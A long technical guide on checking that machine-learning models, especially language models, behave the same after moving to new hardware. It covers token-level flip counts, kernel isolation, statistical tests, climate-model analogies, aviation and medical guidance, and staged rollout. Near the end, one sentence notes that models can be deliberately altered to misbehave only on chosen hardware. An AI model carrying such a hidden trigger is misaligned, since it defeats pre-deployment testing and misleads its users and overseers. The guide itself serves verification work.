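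When a model generates text freely on two types of hardware, few tokens can be compared directly because the two outputs soon diverge. Cooper and colleagues found that in bf16, answers from different types of GPU first diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, although many answers were thousands of tokens long.

The tester should run the model on the same finished text in both environments and record which token it would output at every position. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 comparisons, each with identical preceding text. If the outputs differ at token 65, the comparison at token 66 isn't affected, because both runs continue with the token from the finished text.

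*SpecPilot* (2026) uses this method to check faster ways of generating text. The ordinary engine disagreed with the higher-precision scorer on 0.72% of tokens, almost all of them near-ties. A new system fails if its disagreement rate is more than 0.5 percentage points higher, at 95% confidence, or if it has significantly more disagreements at large margins. The second rule can catch a fault that affects few tokens, because rounding in the ordinary engine rarely overturns a large margin.

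Tests still need to include free generation because an engine can score a finished text in one pass but generates new text one token at a time, using different kernels and a cache. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) tested several small language models and compared each model's results with and without the cache. The results for the initial prompt matched exactly, but every model failed at least one comparison in later steps.

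### Find the layer and swap the kernel

If all the logits match but the answers don't, Huawei advises checking the sampling settings. If the logits don't all match, the tester finds the first token whose logits differ too much and compares the layers that produced it. An ordinary programming mistake can cause a large difference, and *MemVanta* (2026) lists errors in position encoding, normalization and quantization among the possible causes.

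Testers can compare layers by running the whole model on each machine, which shows how the difference grows, or by giving each layer the same saved input on both machines, which shows where new differences arise. Fuadi and colleagues did both, and then isolated a single matrix multiplication. The GPU makers' kernels gave different results for more than 90% of the outputs, and so did a kernel that fixed the order of the larger blocks. When both GPUs added the products one by one in ordinary arithmetic, every output matched. The difference therefore came from the order of addition inside the chips' matrix instructions.

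Raising the precision of one part at a time also helps locate the source of a difference. In Jais, using fp32 everywhere except the MLPs (the blocks that process each token separately) gave 94% of the improvement in logit error, so rounding in the MLPs contributed little to the difference.

*The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) gives the clearest example of tracing a difference to one operation. Chen ran the language model Qwen3-1.7B on a single RTX 4090 and changed only the kernel for 8-bit matrix multiplication. Each kernel reproduced its own eight test texts exactly after a restart, but no complete text was the same under both kernels, even in a larger run with 64 prompts.

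The calculation in these layers is

y = (Σ aₖwₖ) × s_a × s_w,

where a and w are 8-bit integers, and s_a and s_w are scales that turn the total back into an ordinary number. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter as long as the total fits in 32 bits. The largest product here was 16,256, so even the worst case fits for sums of up to 132,104 terms. The longest in either model that Chen tested had 12,288. The sum could not cause the difference, which left only the scaling and the final rounding to bf16.

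Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent and normally causes no rounding. Chen therefore gave both kernels the same inputs from each of the model's 196 layers and set every scale to a power of two. All 196 outputs matched exactly. With the real scales, the outputs matched for only 8 layers, though just about five numbers in a million differed, none by more than one bf16 step.

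Chen then rounded the weight scales in the model file to the nearest power of two. The two kernels now produced identical text for all 8 prompts, and for all 16 with the larger Qwen3-8B. This is strong evidence for the suspected cause, because removing it removed the effect. But rounding the scales also alters the model, and Chen did not measure its accuracy afterwards, so this is not a ready-made fix.

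The method has limits. With the new scales, vLLM and SGLang still agreed on only one of eight texts, so other parts of the engines also differ. Chen never tried the checks on a deliberately faulty kernel, so nobody knows how reliably they would catch one. Even with the same kernel, scoring a text in one pass instead of token by token changed 2.9% of choices, and Chen could not establish why.

### Predict flips without the new machine

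An engineer may have to choose a chip before getting access to it. They can still identify which answers are at risk by recording every margin on the old machine and picking out those smaller than the expected change.

It is hard to know what change to expect, because a margin limit measured on one model and format can be far too low for another. In Zhang and Chu's smaller language model, TF32 never flipped a decision with a margin above 0.082, but fp8 flipped one with a margin of 8.4. When Chen compared the two kernels on the same text, 4.7% of 16,384 choices flipped. The rate was 34% among the 10% of choices with the smallest margins, but some choices with margins of several points also flipped.

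The tester can also imitate rounding differences by adding random noise to each operation. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) gives the formula

x + 2^(e − t) × ξ,

where e is the exponent of x, t is the number of significant binary digits (24 for fp32) and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½. An answer that changes in several noisy runs is likely to be sensitive to a change of chip.

*Fuzzy PyTorch* adds this kind of noise to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to the paper, such tests typically need ten or more runs. It leaves out exponentials, logarithms and the final choice of the largest value, because noise in these operations gave unreliable results. The test would therefore miss a difference between two chips' exponential functions.

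Tests that add random noise also miss errors that all point the same way. On the M5 chip's GPU, Apple's MLX library by default cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding them. In one of Zhang and Chu's employment models, this changed 31 decisions, all in the same direction, and 27 of them were about men.

Imitating the target hardware's actual rounding is more accurate. Zhang and Chu did this for small neural networks and recorded their predictions before running the networks. They predicted exactly which decisions would change on the M5 and in TF32 on an RTX 4090 and an H100. On an RTX A6000, which they had not studied before, the prediction failed for one model. They did not try to predict changed decisions in language models this way.

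### Medical models on several GPUs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, a paper that appeared in September 2026, compared medical models on one GPU with the same models on several. In the simplest test, HuatuoGPT2-7B answered ordinary medical questions on one GPU, and then on two GPUs using an engine called DeepSpeed:

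| Questions | Different outputs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, United States | 3,571 | 14,369 | 24.9% |
| MedQA, Chinese | 8,838 | 34,253 | 25.8% |
| webMedQA | 7,517 | 16,407 | 45.8% |

These counts may include answers that differ only in wording, so they don't show that a quarter of the diagnoses changed. The engine and the number of GPUs also changed together, and Wang and colleagues don't describe repeating the single-GPU run.

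The researchers then searched for inputs that would expose a difference. For images, they changed the pixels slightly until the model was right when run on one GPU and wrong when run on several. This worked on 21% to 43% of images for two image classifiers, and on 32% to 98% for three models that combine images and text. Going from two GPUs to four made little difference, which suggests that the engine mattered more than the number of GPUs.

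For text, they added invisible characters to multiple-choice questions to bring the two leading answers closer together. Three of the four language models then gave a different answer on two GPUs than on one for 93% to 100% of questions, and the fourth did so for 43% to 53%.

A search like this shows that a disagreement is possible near an input, but it doesn't measure how often disagreements will happen in a hospital. It also finds near-ties that an ordinary test set may lack, which the tester can use to check whether a repair works. Wang and colleagues found that the layers where the difference between environments grew most were mainly normalization and position encoding, the operations that Ke and colleagues changed to stop training from collapsing. Running only these layers at higher precision reduced the average success rate of the image search from 56% to 21%. For Qwen2.5-VL on vLLM,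 the rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

### Vary the timing

For a robot or vehicle, the tester also varies when each answer arrives. To separate timing from rounding, the tests should run on the old computer, with software that holds back each finished answer:

- Constant delay: raise it in steps from zero to beyond the slowest time expected on the new computer.
- Jitter: keep the average delay the same but vary it. Half of the answers could take 50 ms and half 150 ms, instead of 100 ms for all.
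- Dropped frames: remove a growing share, first one at a time and then in blocks. Losing ten frames in a row is very different from losing every tenth frame.
- Processor load: run the other programs that will share the computer, long enough for it to reach its normal working temperature, because a hot processor may slow down.

The tester plots performance against each of these. Suppose a detector works well up to a delay of 80 ms and then gets rapidly worse. A computer that averages 50 ms may still be unsafe if one frame in twenty takes 120 ms. The tester should therefore record the actual delays on the new computer and replay them on the old one. If the detector does worse on the new computer than it did in the replay, its outputs have probably changed as well as their timing.

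Recorded video is enough for a detector, but a model that steers needs a simulator or a test track.

### Vary the unit, temperature and voltage

A system that uses the physical properties of a chip, such as a neural network on an analogue chip, needs testing on several units, preferably from different production batches. At least one unit should not have been used in training or adjustment. The tester runs each unit at all nine combinations of low, normal and high temperature with low, normal and high supply voltage, within the permitted range. Some tests should also use conditions between the extremes, and some should start before the chip has warmed up.

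If every unit gets worse at high temperatures, the design depends on temperature. If one unit does badly under all conditions, the problem is that unit. When digital chips of the same model run the same program with a fixed order of operations, any difference within the permitted range points to a defect.

### Use known answers and extreme values

A known-answer test compares a chip's output with results worked out in advance. Integer arithmetic suits this test because it allows no rounding differences. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) compared 37.9 million output bytes from an 8-bit chip design with an exact software model and found no mismatches. A separate test compared the chip design's translations with those of a floating-point model, and only 5 of 10 were identical. The chip design was therefore computing correctly, and the different translations came from the conversion to 8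 bits. These tests ran on a simulation of the design, so they can't reveal manufacturing defects.

The test values should include extremes, because many faults appear only there. Jais failed completely in fp16 because one of its internal values reached about 120,000, above the fp16 maximum of 65,504. Chen also mentions an Intel library that, on some older processors, adds pairs of 8-bit products and caps each sum at the 16-bit maximum. Large inputs can therefore give wrong sums even if small ones work.

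A good set of test cases includes zero, infinity, NaN, division by zero, the largest and smallest numbers in each format, and unusually large arrays. It also includes long sums. Chen compared two fp8 kernels and found that the share of outputs that differed between them rose from 8% to 53% as the sums grew from 512 to 32,768 terms.

### A small test matrix

Suppose a bf16 language model is moving from accelerator A to accelerator B. The tester scores the same 10,000 token positions in every run and counts flips relative to an fp32 run on A. The numbers below are invented:

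| Run | Flips | Largest margin that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A, bf16, batch of 1 | 80 | 0.25 |
| The same run repeated | the same 80 | 0.25 |
| A, bf16, batch of 32 | 84 | 0.25 |
| B, fp32, batch of 1 | 0 | none |
| B, bf16, batch of 1 | 86 | 0.31 |
| The same run repeated | the same 86 | 0.31 |
| B, bf16, batch of 32 | 83 | 0.25 |

This pattern suggests ordinary rounding. B flips about as many choices as A, only at small margins, and the flips disappear in fp32. The two accelerators could still disagree with each other on up to 166 positions, if none of their flips coincide. Other patterns would lead to different conclusions:

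| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A's repeat run gives different flips | A's own results vary | Measure or remove this variation before testing B |
| B flips choices with large margins, even in fp32 | A faulty or different operation | Give each layer the same input on A and B |
| Large-margin flips appear at only one batch size | The kernel for that size | Swap that kernel |
| One unit of B differs from the others | A defective chip | Run known-answer tests on that unit |
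| The fixed text agrees, but free generation scores worse | The cache, the step-by-step kernels or the sampling settings | Compare single generation steps |
| The outputs agree, but the whole system does worse | Timing, or the software that reads the outputs | Run the delay tests and check that software |

For a quantized model, the tester should first compare two trusted kernels on A, because Chen's results show that rounding can overturn large margins there.

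None of these tests shows that an answer is correct. If A and B share a mistake in the model or its code, they will give the same wrong answer. The tests can also miss a defect that appears once a month, or a fault that occurs only with a batch size and text length nobody tried. Zhang and Chu add that a new driver, library or accelerator makes earlier results out of date, so the tester has to score the same inputs again after each change.

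## How much testing is enough before a model is moved

After counting the flips between an old machine and a new one, an engineer still has to decide whether the new machine is good enough to use. In the drone-board comparison, for example, Michelson and colleagues gave the language model LFM2 2.6B the same 1,999 questions on a Mac and on a small RB3 board:

| | Right on the board | Wrong on the board |
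|---|---|---|
| Right on the Mac | 1,307 | 79 |
| Wrong on the Mac | 59 | 554 |

The model changed its answer on 224 questions, or 11%. These are the 79, the 59, and 86 of the 554. On those 86, it gave two different wrong answers.

### Comparing the same questions on both machines

A paired test compares two machines question by question. The usual one for right and wrong answers is McNemar's test. The 1,307 questions that both machines got right and the 554 that both got wrong don't show which machine is more accurate, so the test uses only the 138 that one machine got right and the other got wrong. If the machines were equally accurate, either would be equally likely to be the one that was right, so the Mac would be right on about 69 of the 138, with a standard deviation of about 5.9. It was right on 79, which is 1.7 standard deviations more.

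McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance. If b is the number of questions that only the old machine gets right and c the number that only the new one gets right, it is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (79 − 59)² / 138 = 2.9.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84, the usual threshold, about 5% of the time. The result is below this threshold, so the drop in accuracy on the board is not statistically significant. Michelson and colleagues used an exact version of the test and got a p-value of 0.11.

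Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(b + c) / n, or 0.59 percentage points here. If the two machines had answered separate sets of 1,999 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.47 points, and the tester would have needed about six times as many questions to get the same precision.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

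LFM2 lost 1.0 point on the board, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.15 points to a loss of 2.15. The result is therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of two points. *Offline AI Modules* (2026), which tested language models on small computers, warns that a non-significant result doesn't establish equivalence. It used 400 test items, so an accuracy of 85% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way.

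If a non-significant result counts as a pass, an engineer can also make a board more likely to pass by asking fewer questions. With the same proportions, McNemar's statistic for LFM2 would be about 0.7 with a quarter of the original number of questions, and 14.5, which is highly significant, with five times the original number.

An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that the difference is small. The tester first chooses a tolerated loss m, and the new machine passes only if the data rule out a larger one. For 95% confidence, the condition is approximately

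(b − c) / n + 1.645 × √(b + c) / n < m.

For LFM2, the left-hand side is 1.97 points, so the board would just pass if the tolerated loss were 2 points and fail if it were 1 point. At 97.5% confidence, the left-hand side would be 2.15 points, and the board would fail the 2-point limit too. The tester should therefore fix both the limit and the confidence level before seeing the results.

A non-inferiority test checks only for a loss of accuracy. A full equivalence test also checks that any gain stays within a set limit. A gain in accuracy does no harm by itself, but an unexpectedly large one suggests that something other than the hardware has changed.

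A small pilot run can show how many questions the full test needs. Let D be the share of questions that exactly one machine gets right. If the two machines are in fact equally accurate, the new one has about an 80% chance of passing with

n = 6.2 × D / m²

questions. D was 6.9% for LFM2, so a tolerated loss of 1 point requires about 4,300 questions and 0.5 points requires about 17,000. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, which changed fewer answers, D was only 1.25%, and about 800 questions would be enough for a 1-point limit.

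### Choosing the limits

The tolerated loss depends on the consequences of a wrong answer, so no formula can supply it. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 100 more wrong decisions daily. This may be acceptable if a person checks each decision, but not if a drone acts on it immediately.

The tester also needs a flip limit, a maximum share of changed answers, because accuracy can stay the same when newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. A sensible starting point is the variation that users already accept. If changing the batch size on the old machine alters 3% of answers and nobody has complained, a limit of 4% would keep the new machine close to normal, and LFM2's 11% would exceed it. If the old machine's answers are exactly repeatable and somebody has approved them one by one, the limit may have to be zero, with a person reviewing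 every change.

Dangerous changes, such as a switch from returning to base to climbing above the permitted height, need their own limit. If no such change appears in n random questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,999 questions this is 0.15%, or 15 in every 10,000 decisions.

### Rare faults

A fault that affects few requests can escape a large accuracy test. In Anthropic's 2025 incidents, the routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. The chance that n random requests include at least one affected by a fault of this size is

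1 − 0.992ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at n = 373.

Including an affected request is much easier than noticing it. Assume, for illustration, that affected requests lose 20 points of accuracy. The average then falls by only

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points.

A test of 10,000 questions at 80% accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 points, so it could not reliably detect a drop of about 0.16 points. The tester would need 250,000 questions to reduce the standard error to half the size of the drop.

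A paired test can do better if the answers are otherwise stable. Among 10,000 requests, the fault would affect 80 and turn about 16 correct answers into wrong ones. If ordinary rounding causes no flips, 16 new errors are obvious. But at LFM2's rate, about 1,100 answers would change anyway, making the 16 hard to find. Turning on deterministic inference before looking for rare faults therefore helps, as does examining only the flips with large margins. Checking for a direct symptom, such as characters from the wrong alphabet, can be even more sensitive.

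The figure of 373 also applies only if the requests are an independent random sample of real traffic. If the system sends all of a user's requests to one server, 373 requests from one account are closer to one observation than to 373.

### How climate scientists check a new computer

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for years. Their models are chaotic, so a rounding difference eventually changes the weather on every simulated day, although the long-term climate may stay the same. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) notes that bit-for-bit identical results are often unattainable, so scientists test whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones, for example with ensemble consistency testing.

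*HECT* (2020) describes the procedure for the Community Earth System Model, a widely used climate model. Scientists run a trusted version many times, changing the starting temperatures by only about 10⁻¹⁴ each time, and the spread of the results shows how much variation is normal. They then run the model on the new computer and check whether its results fall within that spread. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports that scientists used this method when a US research centre replaced its Yellowstone supercomputer with Cheyenne.

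The same idea works for a language model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 85.4% and 88.6% on MATH500 in six A100 configurations, all in bf16. The mean was 86.7% and the standard deviation 1.14 points. The distance of a new score x from the mean μ, in standard deviations σ, is

z = (x − μ) / σ.

A score of 85.5% on a new accelerator would give a z of −1.0, which is unremarkable. A score of 82% would give −4.1 and call for an investigation. Six runs are too few to set a precise limit, but they are a much better guide than one.

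*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) used scores of this kind to check a new version of the atmospheric model NICAM. An AI agent had translated the program from Fortran into C++ so that it could run on different kinds of processor. Unit tests gave each translated routine the same inputs as the original and compared the outputs. These tests missed that the new program skipped a step that reconstructs some of the data, presumably because they gave each routine complete inputs. The study therefore also compared whole 10-day simulations.

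Developers can combine exact and statistical tests. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes an ocean model rewritten for GPUs, with about 640 automatic tests. One checks that the released configuration reproduces a stored run bit for bit, which exposes any accidental change immediately. The researchers worked from an intermediate version in C, but they also compared the finished model with the original Fortran program, which could reveal mistakes from either translation. A language-model team could likewise require bit-identical output after a routine software change on the same chip, and use statistical limits only when the chip changes.

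Consistency tests have two weaknesses when engineers apply them to learned models. First, they compare overall statistics, which is what a climate scientist cares about, but a drone operator also needs to know whether particular decisions have changed. Second, a test with few runs may miss a real difference, as a McNemar test on a small sample can. *HECT* partly addresses the first weakness by training a classifier to distinguish old results from new ones without first averaging them over the globe, so a warm error in one region can't cancel out a cold error in another.

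### Aviation requirements

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives the most detailed answer to how much work a hardware change requires. Its concept paper of March 2024 asks companies to do the following:

- state in advance how far the outputs on the target computer may differ from those of the trained model, along with limits on memory and worst-case running time
- check that converting or optimising the model has not harmed its required properties
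- analyse the differences between the training computer and the one used for verification, unless all the verification takes place on the target computer
- repeat the performance test with the test data, and also test stability and robustness
- test the model on the target computer, and again with the sensors and other systems it will work with

The paper applies all of these objectives again if a company later moves an approved model to a new computer. It generally doesn't require new data collection, labelling or training, so the company can reuse its evidence for those stages. Outside aviation too, it seems sensible to keep the evidence about the data and gather new evidence about everything after training. EASA adds that GPUs will need their own guidance, because existing hardware guidance doesn't cover features such as their non-deterministic scheduling.

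The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can turn the paper's objectives into conditions for individual projects, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three aerospace company engineers, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They also stress that an earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over to a new computer. They describe the US approach as more gradual, with the Federal Aviation Administration agreeing the evidence for each project separately.

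Binding European rules are still in preparation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period on EASA's first proposed AI rules had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of the concept paper that covers more kinds of AI. A company applying for approval now should check the 2024 wording against the new version.

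The industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is also unfinished. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that it divides development into a design stage and a stage of implementation and verification on the target hardware. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two organisations writing the standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and then stay fixed, and it will exclude the two most safety-critical levels of aircraft equipment.

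### Medical-device guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in August 2025 on plans for changing AI software in medical devices. A manufacturer can describe future changes in such a plan and then make them without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some modifications still require a new application, so a manufacturer who expects to replace a device's processor should find out whether a plan can cover the replacement before relying on one.

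The FDA also published broader draft guidance in January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of devices with AI software, and what manufacturers should submit. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned documents, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026. The draft shows manufacturers what the FDA is considering, but it isn't a settled requirement to test every model on its target hardware.

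### Testing and recording the deployed configuration

The final test should use the exact configuration that will go into service, with requests sent by the same route as users' requests. Estimates from another machine can be badly wrong. Michelson and colleagues found that two language models took about 12 times as long on the board as on the Mac, but a third took 17.3 times as long. Multiplying the third model's Mac time by 12 would have underestimated its time on the board by about 30%.

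The tester should also confirm that the model is working before interpreting its score. In the same study, one 4-bit conversion of the language model Gemma 3n produced NaN instead of logits on all six sampled requests. Without this check, the model would have seemed weak rather than broken. A corrected conversion scored 70.2%, the best result of any text-generating model in the study.

A useful record lists the chip model, the number of chips, the number format, the batch limits, the sampling settings, and the versions of the driver, compiler, libraries and inference engine. It also includes hashes of the weights and test inputs. If the tester stores the outputs and margins too, the next comparison won't require the old machine, which may no longer exist by then.

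Research from 2026 also shows that people can deliberately alter a model to misbehave only on chosen hardware. A model that passes its tests on one platform may therefore still misbehave on another.

### When to test again

An engineer is more likely to retest after a small change if the rules are already in writing. These are reasonable minimums:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Driver, compiler, library or inference engine | Saved inputs, known-answer tests and a short run of free generation |
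| Batch limits or kernel settings | Saved inputs at several batch sizes and text lengths |
| Number of chips per model | Saved inputs, free generation and timing |
| Chip model or maker | The full test, with the loss and flip limits |
| Number format | The full test, plus refusals, rarer languages and any knowledge removed from the model |
| Replacement chip of the same model | Known-answer tests for a digital chip, the full test for an analogue one |
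| Routing of requests | A check of which configuration answers each type of request |

Each model needs its own test. In Michelson and colleagues' study, converting from 16 bits to 4 lowered LFM2's score by only 1.25 points, but it lowered the score of another small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, by 20 points.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release sends a small share of the traffic to the new machines first. If a company spreads 1% of its requests over many new servers, each server will process small batches and may never use the kernels it will need under full load. It is better to send that 1% to a few servers and keep them busy. Each stage should also last long enough to include the busiest hours.

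The size of the first stage determines how rare a fault it is likely to reveal. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a first stage of 1,000 requests will almost certainly include an affected one. If the fault affects one request in 10,000, the chance is only 9.5%, and raising it to 95% takes about 30,000 requests.

A robot or vehicle can't safely try out a new computer on 1% of its decisions. Instead, the new computer can receive the live sensor data and compute commands while the old one stays in control. This reveals changed or late outputs, but it can't replace the tests in a simulator or on a test track.

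### Testing in production

After the release, the company should keep sending a fixed set of test requests through the public route, much as Moonshot does to check companies that host its Kimi models. If privacy rules allow, it can also rerun a sample of real requests on a trusted machine and compare each new answer with the original.

Daily tests need a stricter threshold than a single test before release. If a healthy system has a 5% chance of failing each day's test, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

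1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Engineers would soon ignore the alarms. With a daily false-alarm chance of 0.1%, the monthly chance falls to about 3%, but small faults take longer to detect. One compromise is to repeat the test with more questions after a mild warning and to return traffic to the old machines at once after a severe one. Returning traffic is possible only if the company keeps the old machines running until the new ones have been through a period of normal use.
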